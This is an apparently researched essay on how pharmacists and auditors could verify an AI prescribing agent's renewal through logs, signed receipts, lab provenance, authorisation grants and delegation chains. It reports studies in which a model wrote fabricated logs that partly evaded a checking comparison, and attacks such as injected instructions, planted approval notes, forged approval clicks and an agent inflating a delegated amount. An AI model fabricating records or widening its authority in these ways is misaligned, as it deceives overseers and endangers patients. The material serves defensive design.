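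In 84 runs with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations that the researchers had made to copies of the logs. The check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions flagged 15, all of which were incomplete. In an earlier set, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but falsely flagged 37 of 115 clean logs under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. After they added more exceptions, it falsely flagged one. A model that knew the rules later wrote 100 fabrications to get past the comparison, and 35 succeeded. After the comparison was repaired, it caught all 50 attempts in a second round.

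A log can be incomplete without anyone being dishonest. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, exactly as released. Its saved logs looked complete but were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model requested several tools at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model to make a single request, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

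An outside log can also be wrong if it records data that has already been altered. In 14 further runs, the harness was set to change failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so any false result also appeared in the log of messages to and from the model. The record of processes still exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The clinical equivalent would be software that changed a creatinine value on its way to the model. A perfect copy of the model's messages would contain the wrong number, and only the laboratory's record would show the right one.

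### What investigators get from a log

Logs are still indispensable for finding out what went wrong. Dai and colleagues had three language models try to identify the fault an agent had been working on. With the harness's log, the models succeeded in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. With only the finished code, none succeeded in more than 17%. Similarly, a clinic looking into a bad renewal without a log would have only the prescription and the patient's chart, and little idea where to start.

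The readers were much worse at judging whether a log was genuine. One model caught 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. So an expert who reads the metformin log carefully and finds nothing odd has not shown that it is accurate.

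An operator's log can be strong evidence against the operator. If the log shows that the agent used a fourteen-month-old creatinine result and sent the renewal without a signature, the operator can hardly claim that its own record is biased against it. Most faults are probably mistakes, and software often records its mistakes accurately.

Early checkpoints also commit the operator to a version of events before anybody knows which renewals will be disputed. To hide a bad renewal, the operator would have to falsify the log almost immediately and make it agree with the laboratory's and pharmacy's records.

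### Who else could record the renewal

A prescription has an advantage over a file edited on one computer because it passes through the systems of several organisations, each of which could write part of an independent record.

| Possible writer | What it could record about the metformin renewal | What it would not see |
|---|---|---|
| E-prescribing network, which carries prescriptions to pharmacies | Sender, patient, drug, dose, pharmacy and time | The creatinine result, and prescriptions sent by phone or fax |
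| Laboratory system | The result it issued and any request made directly to it | What the agent did with the result, or whether it read a copy elsewhere |
| Clinic's record system | Which results the agent's account opened, and when | Which of those results the agent used |
| Pharmacy | The renewal it received and what it dispensed | Renewals sent to other pharmacies |
| Model provider | The text that went into and came out of the model | Whether that text matched the laboratory's record |

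Which of these records count as independent depends on who runs the agent. If an outside company runs it, the clinic's record system can serve as a check. If the clinic runs it, that system belongs to the party being checked, so records from the laboratory and the network matter more.

A prescription network's list shows every renewal the agent sent if the agent has no other way to send prescriptions. Otherwise, even a complete list leaves out any renewals sent through a second network or by fax.

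The model provider could also keep an independent record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched the outside log byte for byte. For a clinical agent, those copies would contain health information, so the arrangement would depend on privacy terms and on how long the provider kept them. It would add nothing if the provider was also the operator.

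### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Most of these organisations keep records for their own purposes, and a pharmacist could not easily obtain them or check them in the formats used. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt for what the service received and did. The agent and its operator do not hold the service's key, so they cannot forge the receipt.

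In Figuera's protocol, called Sello, the agent presents a signed token that shows its authorisation and contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, here the clinic. The steps are:

1. The service checks the token's signature, then carries out the request or refuses it.
2. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and digests of what it received and returned.
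3. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
4. It posts the receipt to a public Merkle-tree log, which returns an inclusion proof.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the proofs and signatures, and decrypts the contents.

The cryptography takes little computing time. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, excluding the time needed to reach a public log over a network.

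For the metformin renewal, the most useful receipt would come from the laboratory, if the agent had fetched the result there. It could show that the laboratory sent the agent a file with a particular digest at 09:14, and the pharmacist could compare that with the digest of the laboratory report. But Sello encrypts receipts for the agent's owner, so the clinic would have to decrypt this one and pass it on. Because the laboratory signs the encrypted version, the clinic would also need a way to prove that the decrypted contents were genuine.

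A set of valid receipts may be incomplete. If a log holds twenty matching receipts and its operator returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. Figuera suggests using signed statements that a search result is complete, downloading the whole log, or posting receipts to several logs. None of these would help if the agent avoided services that issue receipts, or if a service colluded with the operator. Receipts also reduce privacy, because the unencrypted part of each one identifies the service that signed it, which can be revealing in itself if the service is a specialist clinic or laboratory.

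The biggest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera put at zero when the draft appeared in May 2026. Services have little reason to sign receipts that benefit someone else. Pharmacies and laboratories already record the orders they receive, so signing receipts might be a smaller step for them than for most web services, but someone would still have to pay for it.

### Receipts signed on the operator's side

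In most existing formats, the operator or its software holds the signing key, which is easier because no outside service has to cooperate. Figuera compares Sello with seven of these formats. Sahu's draft, which appeared later, works the same way they do.

| Format | Who signs | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sahu's draft | A control program beside the agent | Hash chain that anyone with the public key can check offline |
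| Agent Receipts | The agent's platform | Uses a web standard for signed credentials |
| Agent Passport System | The agent that acts | Separate receipts for actions, limits of authority, custody and challenges |
| Pipelock | A separate process that the operator runs | Signing by an outside witness is planned |
| Farley's IETF draft | Whoever runs the program between agent and tool | Records decisions to allow or refuse access |
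| AgentROA | The operator's outgoing gateway | Receipts intended for a transparency log |
| Attested Intelligence | A gateway under the operator's control | Chained receipts packaged for offline checking |
| Signet | The tool server also signs its responses | Can encrypt receipts |
| Sello | The receiving service | Encrypted receipts in a public log |

Moving the signing key out of the agent is worthwhile because a separate signing program can still record what the agent tried to do if a malicious instruction takes over the model. This helps protect the operator from its own agent, but the pharmacist still has to trust the operator, who can change or bypass the signing program.

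Unsurprisingly, Sello, which Figuera designed, is the only entry in Figuera's comparison with all four properties it looks for. The comparison also seems to underrate Signet. It gives Signet no credit for signing by the receiver, although Figuera describes the tool server as signing responses with its own key.

Sahu says that an operator using the operator-side format can claim that nobody has altered the log since the software wrote it, but not that the log shows everything the agent did. The timestamps also come from the operator's own clock. Commercial macOS software already uses the format, but the specification is only an individual draft that expires in February 2027, and Sahu lists several competing drafts.

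### What the law requires of logs

US health privacy law requires logs but leaves their design almost entirely open. The audit-controls standard in the HIPAA Security Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic health information. It does not list the events to record or mention hash chains or independent copies. The duty applies to healthcare organisations covered by HIPAA and to business associates that handle health information for them, as HHS's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017) explains.

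Even so, an access log kept to meet this duty could be useful in the metformin case. It might show that the agent's account opened the newest creatinine result at 09:14, or that the account never opened it.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed extensive changes to the Security Rule in January 2025, but they are not in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) adds that the government now lists the rule as a "long-term action".

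Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on the market. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems. It does not specify who should write the log or whether anyone outside the operator should hold a copy.

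The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, set two starting dates: 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The second group includes medical devices, according to National Law Review, so the duty would apply from August 2028 to a prescribing agent that counted as a high-risk medical device. A system already on the market by then would generally come under the rules only if its design changed significantly afterwards. The Commission may also limit some duties where product law already provides equivalent protection.

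*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for compliance when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. That is a reason to record what the clinician saw before signing the metformin renewal. This would add detail to the log, but if the operator also wrote the extra entries, the pharmacist would have no better reason to believe them than the rest.

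### Blockchain logs

One proposal for making health records traceable is to put the log on a blockchain, a hash-chained log that many computers copy and extend under a shared set of rules. Each participant's copy serves as a checkpoint, so no single operator can rewrite the log unnoticed.

It does little about the other problems. If the operator submits "newest creatinine: 1.4" when the agent read 1.0, the participating computers can check the signature and the format but not the blood sample or the laboratory's files, so they will all preserve the false entry. If the operator never submits a renewal, they have nothing to preserve. Zhao argues that logs kept by smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, also need a second writer for these reasons.

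In a more ambitious design, the laboratory, the clinic and the pharmacy all write to the blockchain, so an auditor can compare their entries and is more likely to notice a missing or false one. But the benefit comes from having several writers, and they could achieve much the same with signed records in ordinary databases and a shared transparency log. A blockchain may be worth the trouble if the organisations cannot agree on who should run that log.

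Smart contracts could also enforce a rule, for example by rejecting a metformin renewal unless the chain contains a recent laboratory result and, if that result is below the threshold, a clinician's signature. This would work only if pharmacies refused every renewal that arrived by another route. An e-prescribing network could enforce the same rule without a blockchain by checking the same records before delivering the renewal.

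Permanence is awkward for health data, which organisations may later have to correct or delete. Designers can store only digests on the chain and keep the patient records elsewhere. If the clinic then loses the creatinine report, nobody can recover the value from the surviving digest or check which result the agent used.

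## Authenticated source data

Even a complete, independent record of the metformin renewal would show only which creatinine result the agent read. The pharmacist also needs to know whether that result was good source data. Four tests help to determine this.

| Test | Question about the creatinine result | Evidence | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named origin | Which laboratory issued it? | A signature that passes with the laboratory's known public key | The agent made the result up |
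| Unaltered content | Is it the same as when the laboratory issued it? | The digest under that signature | Somebody changed 1.4 to 1.0 |
| Right patient | Does it concern this woman? | Patient identifiers, and a match that somebody answers for | It belongs to another woman with the same name |
| Currency | Has a newer or corrected result replaced it? | A dated statement from whoever holds the results | The agent used last year's result |

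A result that passes the first three tests is authentic but may be out of date. It needs to pass all four before it can support a renewal.

A result can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. Suppose a nurse draws blood from two patients and swaps the labels. The laboratory measures 1.0 mg/dL in the tube with the woman's name on it, then signs and sends the report, although her real value is 1.4. The report passes every test because the right-patient test compares identifiers on records and doesn't check whose blood is in the tube. Laboratories sometimes catch swaps by comparing a result with the patient's earlier ones, but that comparison would miss this swap because the false value matches her result from fourteen months ago.

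A correct value can also fail authentication. If an assistant phones the laboratory, hears "1.4" and types it into the chart correctly, the chart has the right number but no evidence that it came from the laboratory.

The right-patient test is harder when records come from several organisations. *MedBeads* (Nakajima, 2026), a paper proposing a design for clinical records that AI systems read, points out that a FHIR patient number is unique only on its own server, so two hospitals can each have a patient 12345. FHIR lets an organisation assert that two patient records concern the same person, but the assertion is only as reliable as the matching behind it, and a digest cannot confirm that the match is correct.

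### How health records carry their origin today

HL7, the standards organisation that publishes FHIR, has a record type for this purpose called Provenance, based on the W3C model. According to HL7's *Resource Provenance*, each Provenance record must point to the data it describes and name at least one responsible party. It can also list the time, the inputs and a signature.

The application that creates or changes the data writes the Provenance record, which HL7 calls a "record-keeping assertion". A separate record type, AuditEvent, logs events as they happen, and the system that responds to a request often writes it. If the agent's software creates the metformin renewal on the clinic's server, it would therefore write the Provenance, and the server would probably write the AuditEvent. The server may ignore Provenance that arrives with new data.

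Most health data seem to be exchanged unsigned. HL7's *Digital Signatures*, a draft page for the next release of FHIR, says that systems generally don't sign data they exchange directly, because they rely on the connection between them, but it gives no figures. A secure connection assures the clinic that the creatinine result came from the laboratory, but the clinic can't use it to prove this to the pharmacist. In the United States, the Provenance rules in HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, the country's base set of FHIR requirements, list the time, the author's organisation and the sender, but not a signature.

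There are exceptions. The NHS's *DM-Provenance* puts a prescription's digital signature in the Provenance record. On the *Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform*, the system that submits a signed document puts the signature there too. Many countries adopted a signed format for COVID-19 vaccination records and test results.

Routine processing can invalidate a record's signature even if the creatinine value stays the same. A server normally assigns an identifier and an update time when it stores a new record, and other systems may rewrite web addresses or codes. Any such change to a signed part invalidates the signature. HL7 therefore defines ways to sign only the parts that should stay fixed, which leaves the other parts unprotected.

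The recipient must also check more than whether a signature is valid. FHIR's rules cover only the mathematical test, which NIST calls verification. Local policy must determine whether the signer was genuine and suited to the purpose, and what the signature commits the signer to. The certificate may name the person who requested it, who may not be the person who signed the result.

### What copying, summarising and re-entry remove

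A creatinine result may pass from the laboratory to a hospital, then to a regional exchange, then to the clinic. In the US, HL7's *Basic Provenance* guidance, from version 7 of US Core (version 9 has since replaced it), focuses on the "last hop" in this chain, meaning the last organisation to make a meaningful clinical change and the system that supplied the data. The people who agreed on this approach thought that someone might need the entire chain, but that it did not matter to the immediate user. Guidance for HL7's *Consolidated CDA (C-CDA)*, a format for exchanging clinical documents, takes the same approach.

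An exchange that only passes data on must preserve the original author information but need not tell the next recipient who sent the data. Participants in the US work also reported that exchanges often received inconsistent author information.

The recorded author can change too. In one of HL7's examples, two organisations hold records of a patient's peanut allergy, one listing the reaction as hives and the other as unknown. A doctor at a third organisation reviews both, enters hives and saves the allergy. Anyone who later requests it receives that doctor's name as the author. The same happens if a doctor accepts outside information without changing it. The reasoning is that whoever accepts the information takes responsibility for it, which is sensible, but the new record no longer leads to the person who took the original history. The rule applies to allergies, medications and problem lists.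 Content that a clinic only stores, such as a clinical note, must keep its original author.

Converting a result to another format creates a new record. Laboratories often send results in an older HL7 format, and intermediate software converts them to FHIR. The software can write a Provenance record of what it did, but saving the original is optional. Suppose it also converts the units, so that 1.4 mg/dL becomes 124 micromoles per litre. If nobody kept the original, the pharmacist cannot check the conversion.

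A summary such as "Kidney function normal" loses more, because it omits the value, the date and the laboratory, and the laboratory's signature on the report does not cover it. Retyping a result by hand makes the clinic the origin. If an assistant reads 1.4 on a fax but types 1.0, and the clinic's system signs the entry, the signature is still valid and correctly identifies the clinic. The pharmacist could catch the mistake only by comparing the entry with the fax or the laboratory's own record, so a copy should be sent with its original or at least a reference to it.

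### HL7's guide for labelling AI output

AI agents produce many more copies, extracts and summaries. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains how to record that AI has produced or altered health data. Its simplest tool is a label with the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", which software can attach to a whole record or a single field. The label does not identify the AI or show whether a clinician reviewed its output.

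A Provenance record supplies the details. HL7's *General Guidance* groups them under the model, its inputs and the process around it. The model's entry can give its name, version and maker, with a model card, a standard description of what the model is for and how its developers trained it. Inputs include the prompt, the patient's data and any clinical guidelines. The process can include human review, automated checks and calls to other tools or agents. For the metformin renewal, a simplified record might look like this:

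```
target    metformin renewal
author    AI system, with version and model card
verifier  named clinician
input     creatinine result, 1.4 mg/dL
input     clinic's renewal policy
input     prompt given to the model
```

One example in the guide is close to what a prescribing agent might do. A provider receives a PDF of a laboratory result, and an AI turns it into a structured patient record and an HbA1c result (a measure of average blood sugar). Once in the chart, that result could easily be mistaken for one the laboratory sent. The AIAST label marks it as extracted by software. The guide covers how to record the extraction, but not how to do it accurately.

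Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the guide's developers were working through comments from HL7's ballot, the formal vote on a draft. A later working build is labelled as a first trial-use standard and depends on a package that HL7 built on 28 October, but it is not an authorised publication. The list of changes since the ballot shows that the developers made the optional AIAST label mandatory, removed their experimental codes and added a way to record how certain an AI's inference was.

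By August, one developer was using the guide in two German medical practices with about ten doctors. His software transcribes speech, hides the patient's identity from the language model, has the model suggest FHIR records and asks a doctor to approve them before it saves them. The guide did not yet explain how to describe several AI systems working in sequence, so his team saves the transcript separately, with its own Provenance record. An agent that relies on several models would need something similar.

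HL7 describes entries under the guide as "declarative statements made by the producing system" and says that detecting AI use is outside the guide's scope. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a person did the work. In the metformin record above, the operator's software would write every line. It could list 1.4 as the input when the calculation used 1.0, or name a clinician who never saw the renewal, and the record would still follow the guide.

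The AIAST label is also easy to lose because it is stored in the record's metadata. One of the signing methods in HL7's draft leaves metadata unsigned so that signatures stay valid when records move between servers. With that method, somebody could remove the label and the signature would still be valid.

Such a record still gives the pharmacist specific things to check, such as the creatinine result with the laboratory and the review with the clinician. If a model or prompt later turns out to be faulty, a clinic can also search for every record that involved it.

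Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a US federal rule of 26 October ends the requirement for certified health record software to show users 31 facts about its predictive tools, such as who built them and what data they were trained on. Those facts described each tool in general, so they would not have shown which creatinine result an agent used.

### MedBeads

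Nakajima's MedBeads design is intended to prevent the losses that come with copying and correcting records. It stores each observation, note or prescription as a "Bead" that nobody can edit. A Bead's name is the digest of its contents, so changing a creatinine value produces a different Bead with a different name. The system corrects a result by adding a new Bead that points to the old one, and withdraws a result by adding a retraction. Software then works out which version is current. A valid retraction always takes precedence, while an amendment takes effect only with the required clinical sign-off.

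The design keeps the unmodified original of any data arriving through FHIR as one Bead and the converted version as another that points back to it. Signatures are separate Beads, each with a stated purpose. A hospital can sign to assert that a result originated there, while the import software can sign only to assert that it fetched and converted the result. Nobody should therefore mistake a successful import for a clinician's approval.

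MedBeads also computes links between Beads from versioned rules. For example, a rule might link kidney function results to metformin prescriptions, so an agent that retrieved the prescription would also receive the latest creatinine result. If the medical guidance changed, the system would recompute the links without changing the underlying facts. When a search reaches a limit on size or depth, the software must report what it left out. Nakajima promises completeness only within these declared rules and limits, and a result that never reached the system would still be missing.

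Nakajima tested the software on the records of 1,135 synthetic patients, which became 961,578 Beads. On one workstation, the software checked every Bead against its digest in 6.5 seconds and rebuilt the search index from the stored Beads in 6 minutes 20 seconds. It derived 659,819 links. Rebuilding the index exposed a bug that had made the software keep different links on different runs. Fixing the bug required no change to any clinical fact, and repeated runs then produced the same links.

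These results show that the design can work at this scale. Nakajima adds that they do not establish that it reduces AI errors, improves treatment, is secure enough for production use or synchronises reliably with a live record system. The test linked items that occurred together in a patient's record, so it did not validate any medical rules. Patient matching across hospitals has been designed but not implemented, and the current software cannot fully rule out links between different patients' records.

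The test is weakest on whether the system uses the current version of a record. The synthetic records contained no chains of corrections, so Nakajima tested corrections mainly with small, purpose-built software tests. A system that selects the current version correctly in those tests may still make mistakes on real charts, which have late results, duplicate patients and copied text.

### Showing that a result is the newest

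The older creatinine report in the metformin case passes the first three tests but fails the fourth, because the newer result has superseded it.

Examining the older report cannot reveal this, because the report and its signature are the same whether or not the laboratory has since measured 1.4. Zhao's argument about the missing log entry applies here too.

An age limit is a partial remedy, because a signed report contains its own date. If the clinic's policy rejected results more than twelve months old, the pharmacist could reject the fourteen-month-old report from its date alone. But an age limit would not help if the older result were five months old and the newer one two days old. Even the newest result can be a poor basis for renewing metformin, for example if it is the patient's only creatinine result and is four years old.

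Written out, the claim that result *r* is the newest at time *T* is:

newest(*r*, *T*) = the record holder has, at time *T*, no result for the same patient and test with a later collection time than *r*

This is a claim about everything the record holder has, so it takes somebody who can search those records to support it. The laboratory could issue a signed statement such as this:

```
issuer     laboratory
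patient    the woman's identifier
test       creatinine in blood
newest     digest of the report with the value 1.4
collected  3 November 2026
status     final, not corrected or withdrawn
pending    no samples awaiting a result
searched   9 November 2026, 09:14
```

The time of the search matters most, because an agent could present an old statement again. A year ago, the laboratory could truthfully have named 1.0 as the newest result. The pharmacist has to compare the search time with the renewal time and apply a limit, perhaps 24 hours. The statement also needs to cover every code under which the laboratory files creatinine, or the search could miss a result from a different analyser. It should rank results by when the blood was drawn, because a sample taken on Monday may be reported after one taken on Tuesday.

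Website certificates pose the same problem, because a certificate's signature remains valid after the issuer revokes it. Issuers therefore publish signed, dated information about which certificates they have revoked. Health systems have some of the parts they would need to do something similar. FHIR already has a standard query for a patient's most recent results. If a laboratory signed its answer together with the query and the time, it would produce most of the statement above.

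The laboratory can vouch only for its own results, and nobody can certify that a result is the newest anywhere. If a hospital measured a creatinine of 1.9 last week and did not share the result, the laboratory's statement would be true, but the renewal would still be based on an old value. The clinic's record system may hold results from several laboratories, but if the clinic also runs the agent, its statement is less independent. A regional exchange may hold more results than either, but they can arrive late.

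"Newest result" in the clinic's policy is therefore too vague to check. The pharmacist could check "newest result held by the clinic or its contracted laboratory within the past 24 hours", because it names the holders who must provide a statement. If either doesn't provide one, the pharmacist should treat compliance as undecidable, even if the attached report passes every other test.

### Patient reports, photographs and outside documents

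Many of the facts behind a prescription never had a signed original. The agent may have to work with what the patient types, a photograph of a pill bottle or a PDF from another hospital. These sources are weaker, but each can still establish something.

| Source | What it can establish | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's statement through a verified account | What the patient reported, and when | Memory, misunderstanding, or a wish to get the drug |
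| Photograph of a pill bottle | The drug, dose, pharmacy and date on the label | Somebody may have edited or generated it, and the prescription may have changed since |
| Unsigned PDF or fax from another clinic | What the document contained on arrival | The sender may not have recorded the facts first, and software may misread them |
| Pharmacy's dispensing history | What the pharmacy handed over | Whether the patient took it, or a doctor has since stopped it |

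A patient's statement is sometimes the best source available. Only she can first report that metformin upsets her stomach or that she has been skipping the evening tablet, so an authenticated message from her is the original record, of which a doctor's later note is a copy. The laboratory, however, holds the original record of her last creatinine and can supply it, so it is a better source than her recollection that the result was "about 1.0". A photograph can also be the original observation. When a referral includes a picture of a rash, the dermatologist will examine the patient anyway, so a poor picture wastes an appointment but is unlikely to determine the treatment.

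How strong the evidence must be also depends on what the agent would do with it. If the woman writes that a hospital doctor told her to stop metformin because of her kidneys, the agent should stop and get a clinician without waiting for a signed letter. Acting on a mistaken warning usually causes a delay. A message that her kidneys are fine should not be enough for an automatic renewal, because a mistake there removes the safeguard. A verification policy can therefore let the agent pause on the word of a weak source but require a stronger one before it proceeds. Delay also carries risks, especially for drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly, so the policy may need different rules for different drugs.

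Weak sources are more useful when they lead to stronger ones. A photograph of a pill bottle's label normally shows the pharmacy's name and a prescription number, which the pharmacy can confirm. While it waits for an answer, a clinic might approve a few days' supply based on the photograph, which limits the harm if the photograph is false. The renewal should include the photograph or a reference to it, because once software has copied "metformin 1,000 mg" from the picture into a structured field, the entry looks exactly like one from the original prescriber.

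## Who allowed the agent to act, and within what limits

A pharmacist may know that the creatinine result is authentic and current without knowing whether anyone allowed the agent to renew the metformin.

An agent might be allowed to renew existing metformin prescriptions for the clinic's own adult patients until 31 December 2026, at an unchanged dose of up to 2,000 mg a day. A clinician would have to sign the renewal if the patient's eGFR is below 45. Each renewal would be checked against these limits.

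| | Question about the renewal | Possible evidence | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which software sent it, and who runs that software? | A signature and a certificate | Any permission to prescribe |
| Access | Could the software write to the clinic's record system? | An access token | A limit on drug or dose |
| Permission | Did the clinic allow this renewal for this patient? | A grant | The clinic's right to give it |
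| Legal authority | Did the law entitle the clinic to allow it? | A clinician's licence, or a state waiver as in Utah | Permission for this particular renewal |

A human prescriber can also have some of the four without the others. A temporary doctor with a working login and an expired licence has identity and access but no legal authority. The prescribing example in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) therefore requires the agent to have a signed statement about the licence from a different source than the one that confirms the patient's record.

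### What an access token permits

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one program act on another system without holding a user's password. The program requests access from an authorisation server and receives a token, which it sends with each request to the other system. The token is tied to "scopes", which are short codes for the kinds of access allowed.

SMART on FHIR applies OAuth to health records. In HL7's *SMART App Launch*, a code names whose data the program may reach, the type of record, and the operations allowed, with letters for create, read, update, delete and search:

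```
patient/Observation.rs       read and search one patient's observations
patient/MedicationRequest.c  create medication requests for one patient
system/MedicationRequest.c   create them with no user involved
```

An agent with the second code can write a prescription for metformin, and the code doesn't stop it from writing one for oxycodone at any dose. HL7 points out the same problem with an app that only needs to add blood pressure readings, because the available code also lets it add every other kind of observation. A wildcard code is broader still and covers record types the server may add in future.

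The current version can narrow a code with search terms, for example to laboratory observations only. A clinic could try to restrict prescriptions by drug this way. But FHIR's standard search terms for medication requests don't include the dose, and the threshold of 45 depends on a different record.

The clinic's server may apply stricter rules of its own and reject a request that the token appears to allow. Neither SMART nor FHIR can describe those rules, so a pharmacist who saw the token still could not work out the agent's real limits. Some clinics won't be able to use these tokens for orders, because record systems have standardised read access much more than the ability to place orders, according to *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for controlling clinical agents. *SMART Permission Tickets*, an early draft, would add a signed ticket that a program can present to several data holders, but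 the ticket would authorise access to data, not a particular order.

### Binding a grant to the action

Banks met this problem earlier. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, explain that ordinary OAuth codes work for "read my profile" but not for "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". Their extension replaces the code with a structured record of the amount, the payee and the account. A clinic could define a similar record for a renewal:

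```
issuer    clinic, signed by a named clinician
agent     the renewal agent's public key
patient   the woman's identifier
drug      metformin 1,000 mg, immediate-release tablet
dose      one tablet twice daily
quantity  180 tablets, no refills
basis     digest of the creatinine report with the value 1.4
policy    version 3
valid     9 November 2026, 09:31, for 24 hours
use       once
```

This grant covers one specific renewal and lists its details, including the dose. The pharmacist's software compares each field with the renewal it received, so the comparison fails if the agent has changed the dose. The agent can't hide the change by editing the grant to match, because the grant's signature would no longer be valid.

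A clinic would not want to sign one of these for every patient. For a patient with an eGFR of 62, it could rely on a standing grant that sets limits for many renewals. The check is then whether the renewal falls within those limits, which is harder than checking for an exact match. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that there is no standard method for deciding whether one request exceeds another, because the meaning of the fields depends on the system. The clinic has to decide in advance, for example, whether "metformin" includes the extended-release tablet, and the pharmacist's software has to apply the same answer.

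*LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules. It also ties a user's confirmation to the state of the underlying records and lets the agent use that confirmation only once. Under this scheme, the clinician's approval in the metformin case would lapse if a new creatinine result arrived between signing and sending. The software takes its facts from the records themselves, so a planted note claiming that the customer has already approved has no effect.

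A signed grant may not match the action. In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) tested a system that issues signed receipts for decisions to allow or block an agent's tool calls. The first version of its verifier checked signatures but did not compare some fields, such as the decision or the tool's name, with the underlying log entry, so it accepted five validly signed receipts that contradicted the log. After Zhou added the comparisons, all 13 test cases produced the expected results.

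Zhou also found that one adapter, a program that translates requests into a common format, joined separate parts of a command into one string before hashing it. Two commands that produced different outputs therefore got the same digest, a fault that no later check can repair. A clinical adapter that dropped the words "extended-release" before hashing would let one grant cover two different products.

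Binding an authorisation to a specific request is most useful if the check happens before the request is sent. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026), a draft specification, ties each decision to the exact bytes of the request before the software sends it. *ClinGuard* passes an order to the record system only if the order's digest is on the authorised list, and it authorises nothing if it cannot verify the policy version or write to its log. Refusing in those cases protects better against misuse, but patients may have to wait for prescription renewals during an outage.

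A clinician who only clicks "Approve" in the agent's own window does not create a grant that the pharmacist can verify. The agent's software writes the text beside the button, records the click and passes on the result. It could display 500 mg and send 1,000 mg, or record a click that never took place. Even if the click is genuine, the pharmacist receives at best a field reading "approved". *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not produce the approval and the approval is bound to exactly what the agent then does. None of the ten agent runtimes examined in the paper produces an approval record that a third party could verify. To turn the click into a grant, a separate service would have to display the complete renewal, and the clinician would have to sign it with a key the agent cannot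 access.

### Delegation from one agent to another

The permission may pass through several hands. A physician lets the clinic run renewals under her supervision, the clinic authorises the renewal agent, and the renewal agent gives part of the job to a second agent that deals with pharmacies. Each party should pass on no more than it received:

scope of physician ⊇ scope of clinic ⊇ scope of first agent ⊇ scope of second agent

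An agent's authority can widen without any forgery. Suppose the renewal agent asks the second agent to "sort out her diabetes medicines". The second agent has its own token, which lets it create any prescription, so it adds a new drug. The pharmacist receives a prescription from software that the clinic authorised, but the clinic did not authorise it to add this drug.

OAuth has a procedure for exchanging one token for another at each step. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier parties listed in the new token are "informational only", and that the standard does not define how to preserve or validate the path. The paper is a draft meant to fix this. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), notes that there is no consistent way to classify the parties in such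 a chain, so a recipient may not be able to tell software from a person.

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested what protections a chain of agents needs by adding them one layer at a time to a simulated reimbursement claim. A client starts the request, and a patient's agent sets out what it authorises, including the maximum amount, the beneficiary and the treatment. A hospital's agent validates the claim, and an insurer's agent decides it.

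| Configuration | What it adds | Median security processing | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing beyond the basic workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed statement of who is calling | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorisation, the path it took and its expiry | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A fresh signature on each request between agents | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

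The checks rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonated senders, altered amounts, expired evidence and repeated requests. In the attack that succeeded, the researchers added the power to approve reimbursements to the powers that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital. The software's path check confirmed that the right parties appeared in the right order but did not compare their powers. The researchers ran this attack on the path check alone, so an outsider attacking the whole system would also have needed the key that protects the evidence.

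In a second experiment, a dishonest insider had that key. C2 protects the evidence with a message authentication code, which resembles a signature except that everyone shares one secret key, so anyone who can check a code can also create one. The hospital's agent changed the maximum from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the code and signed the request with its own valid key, and the request passed every check.

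If the patient's agent had signed the original amount of €120 with an ordinary digital signature, the hospital could not have produced valid evidence for €9,000. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature through the whole chain, or using credentials that an intermediary can restrict but not expand. A pharmacist would also need the clinic's own signed grant and software that compares the limits at each step. The experiment used a fixed path that all four parties knew in advance, and left out revocation and key distribution, so a network of clinics and pharmacies would face problems it did not test.

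### Signing rules for controlled substances

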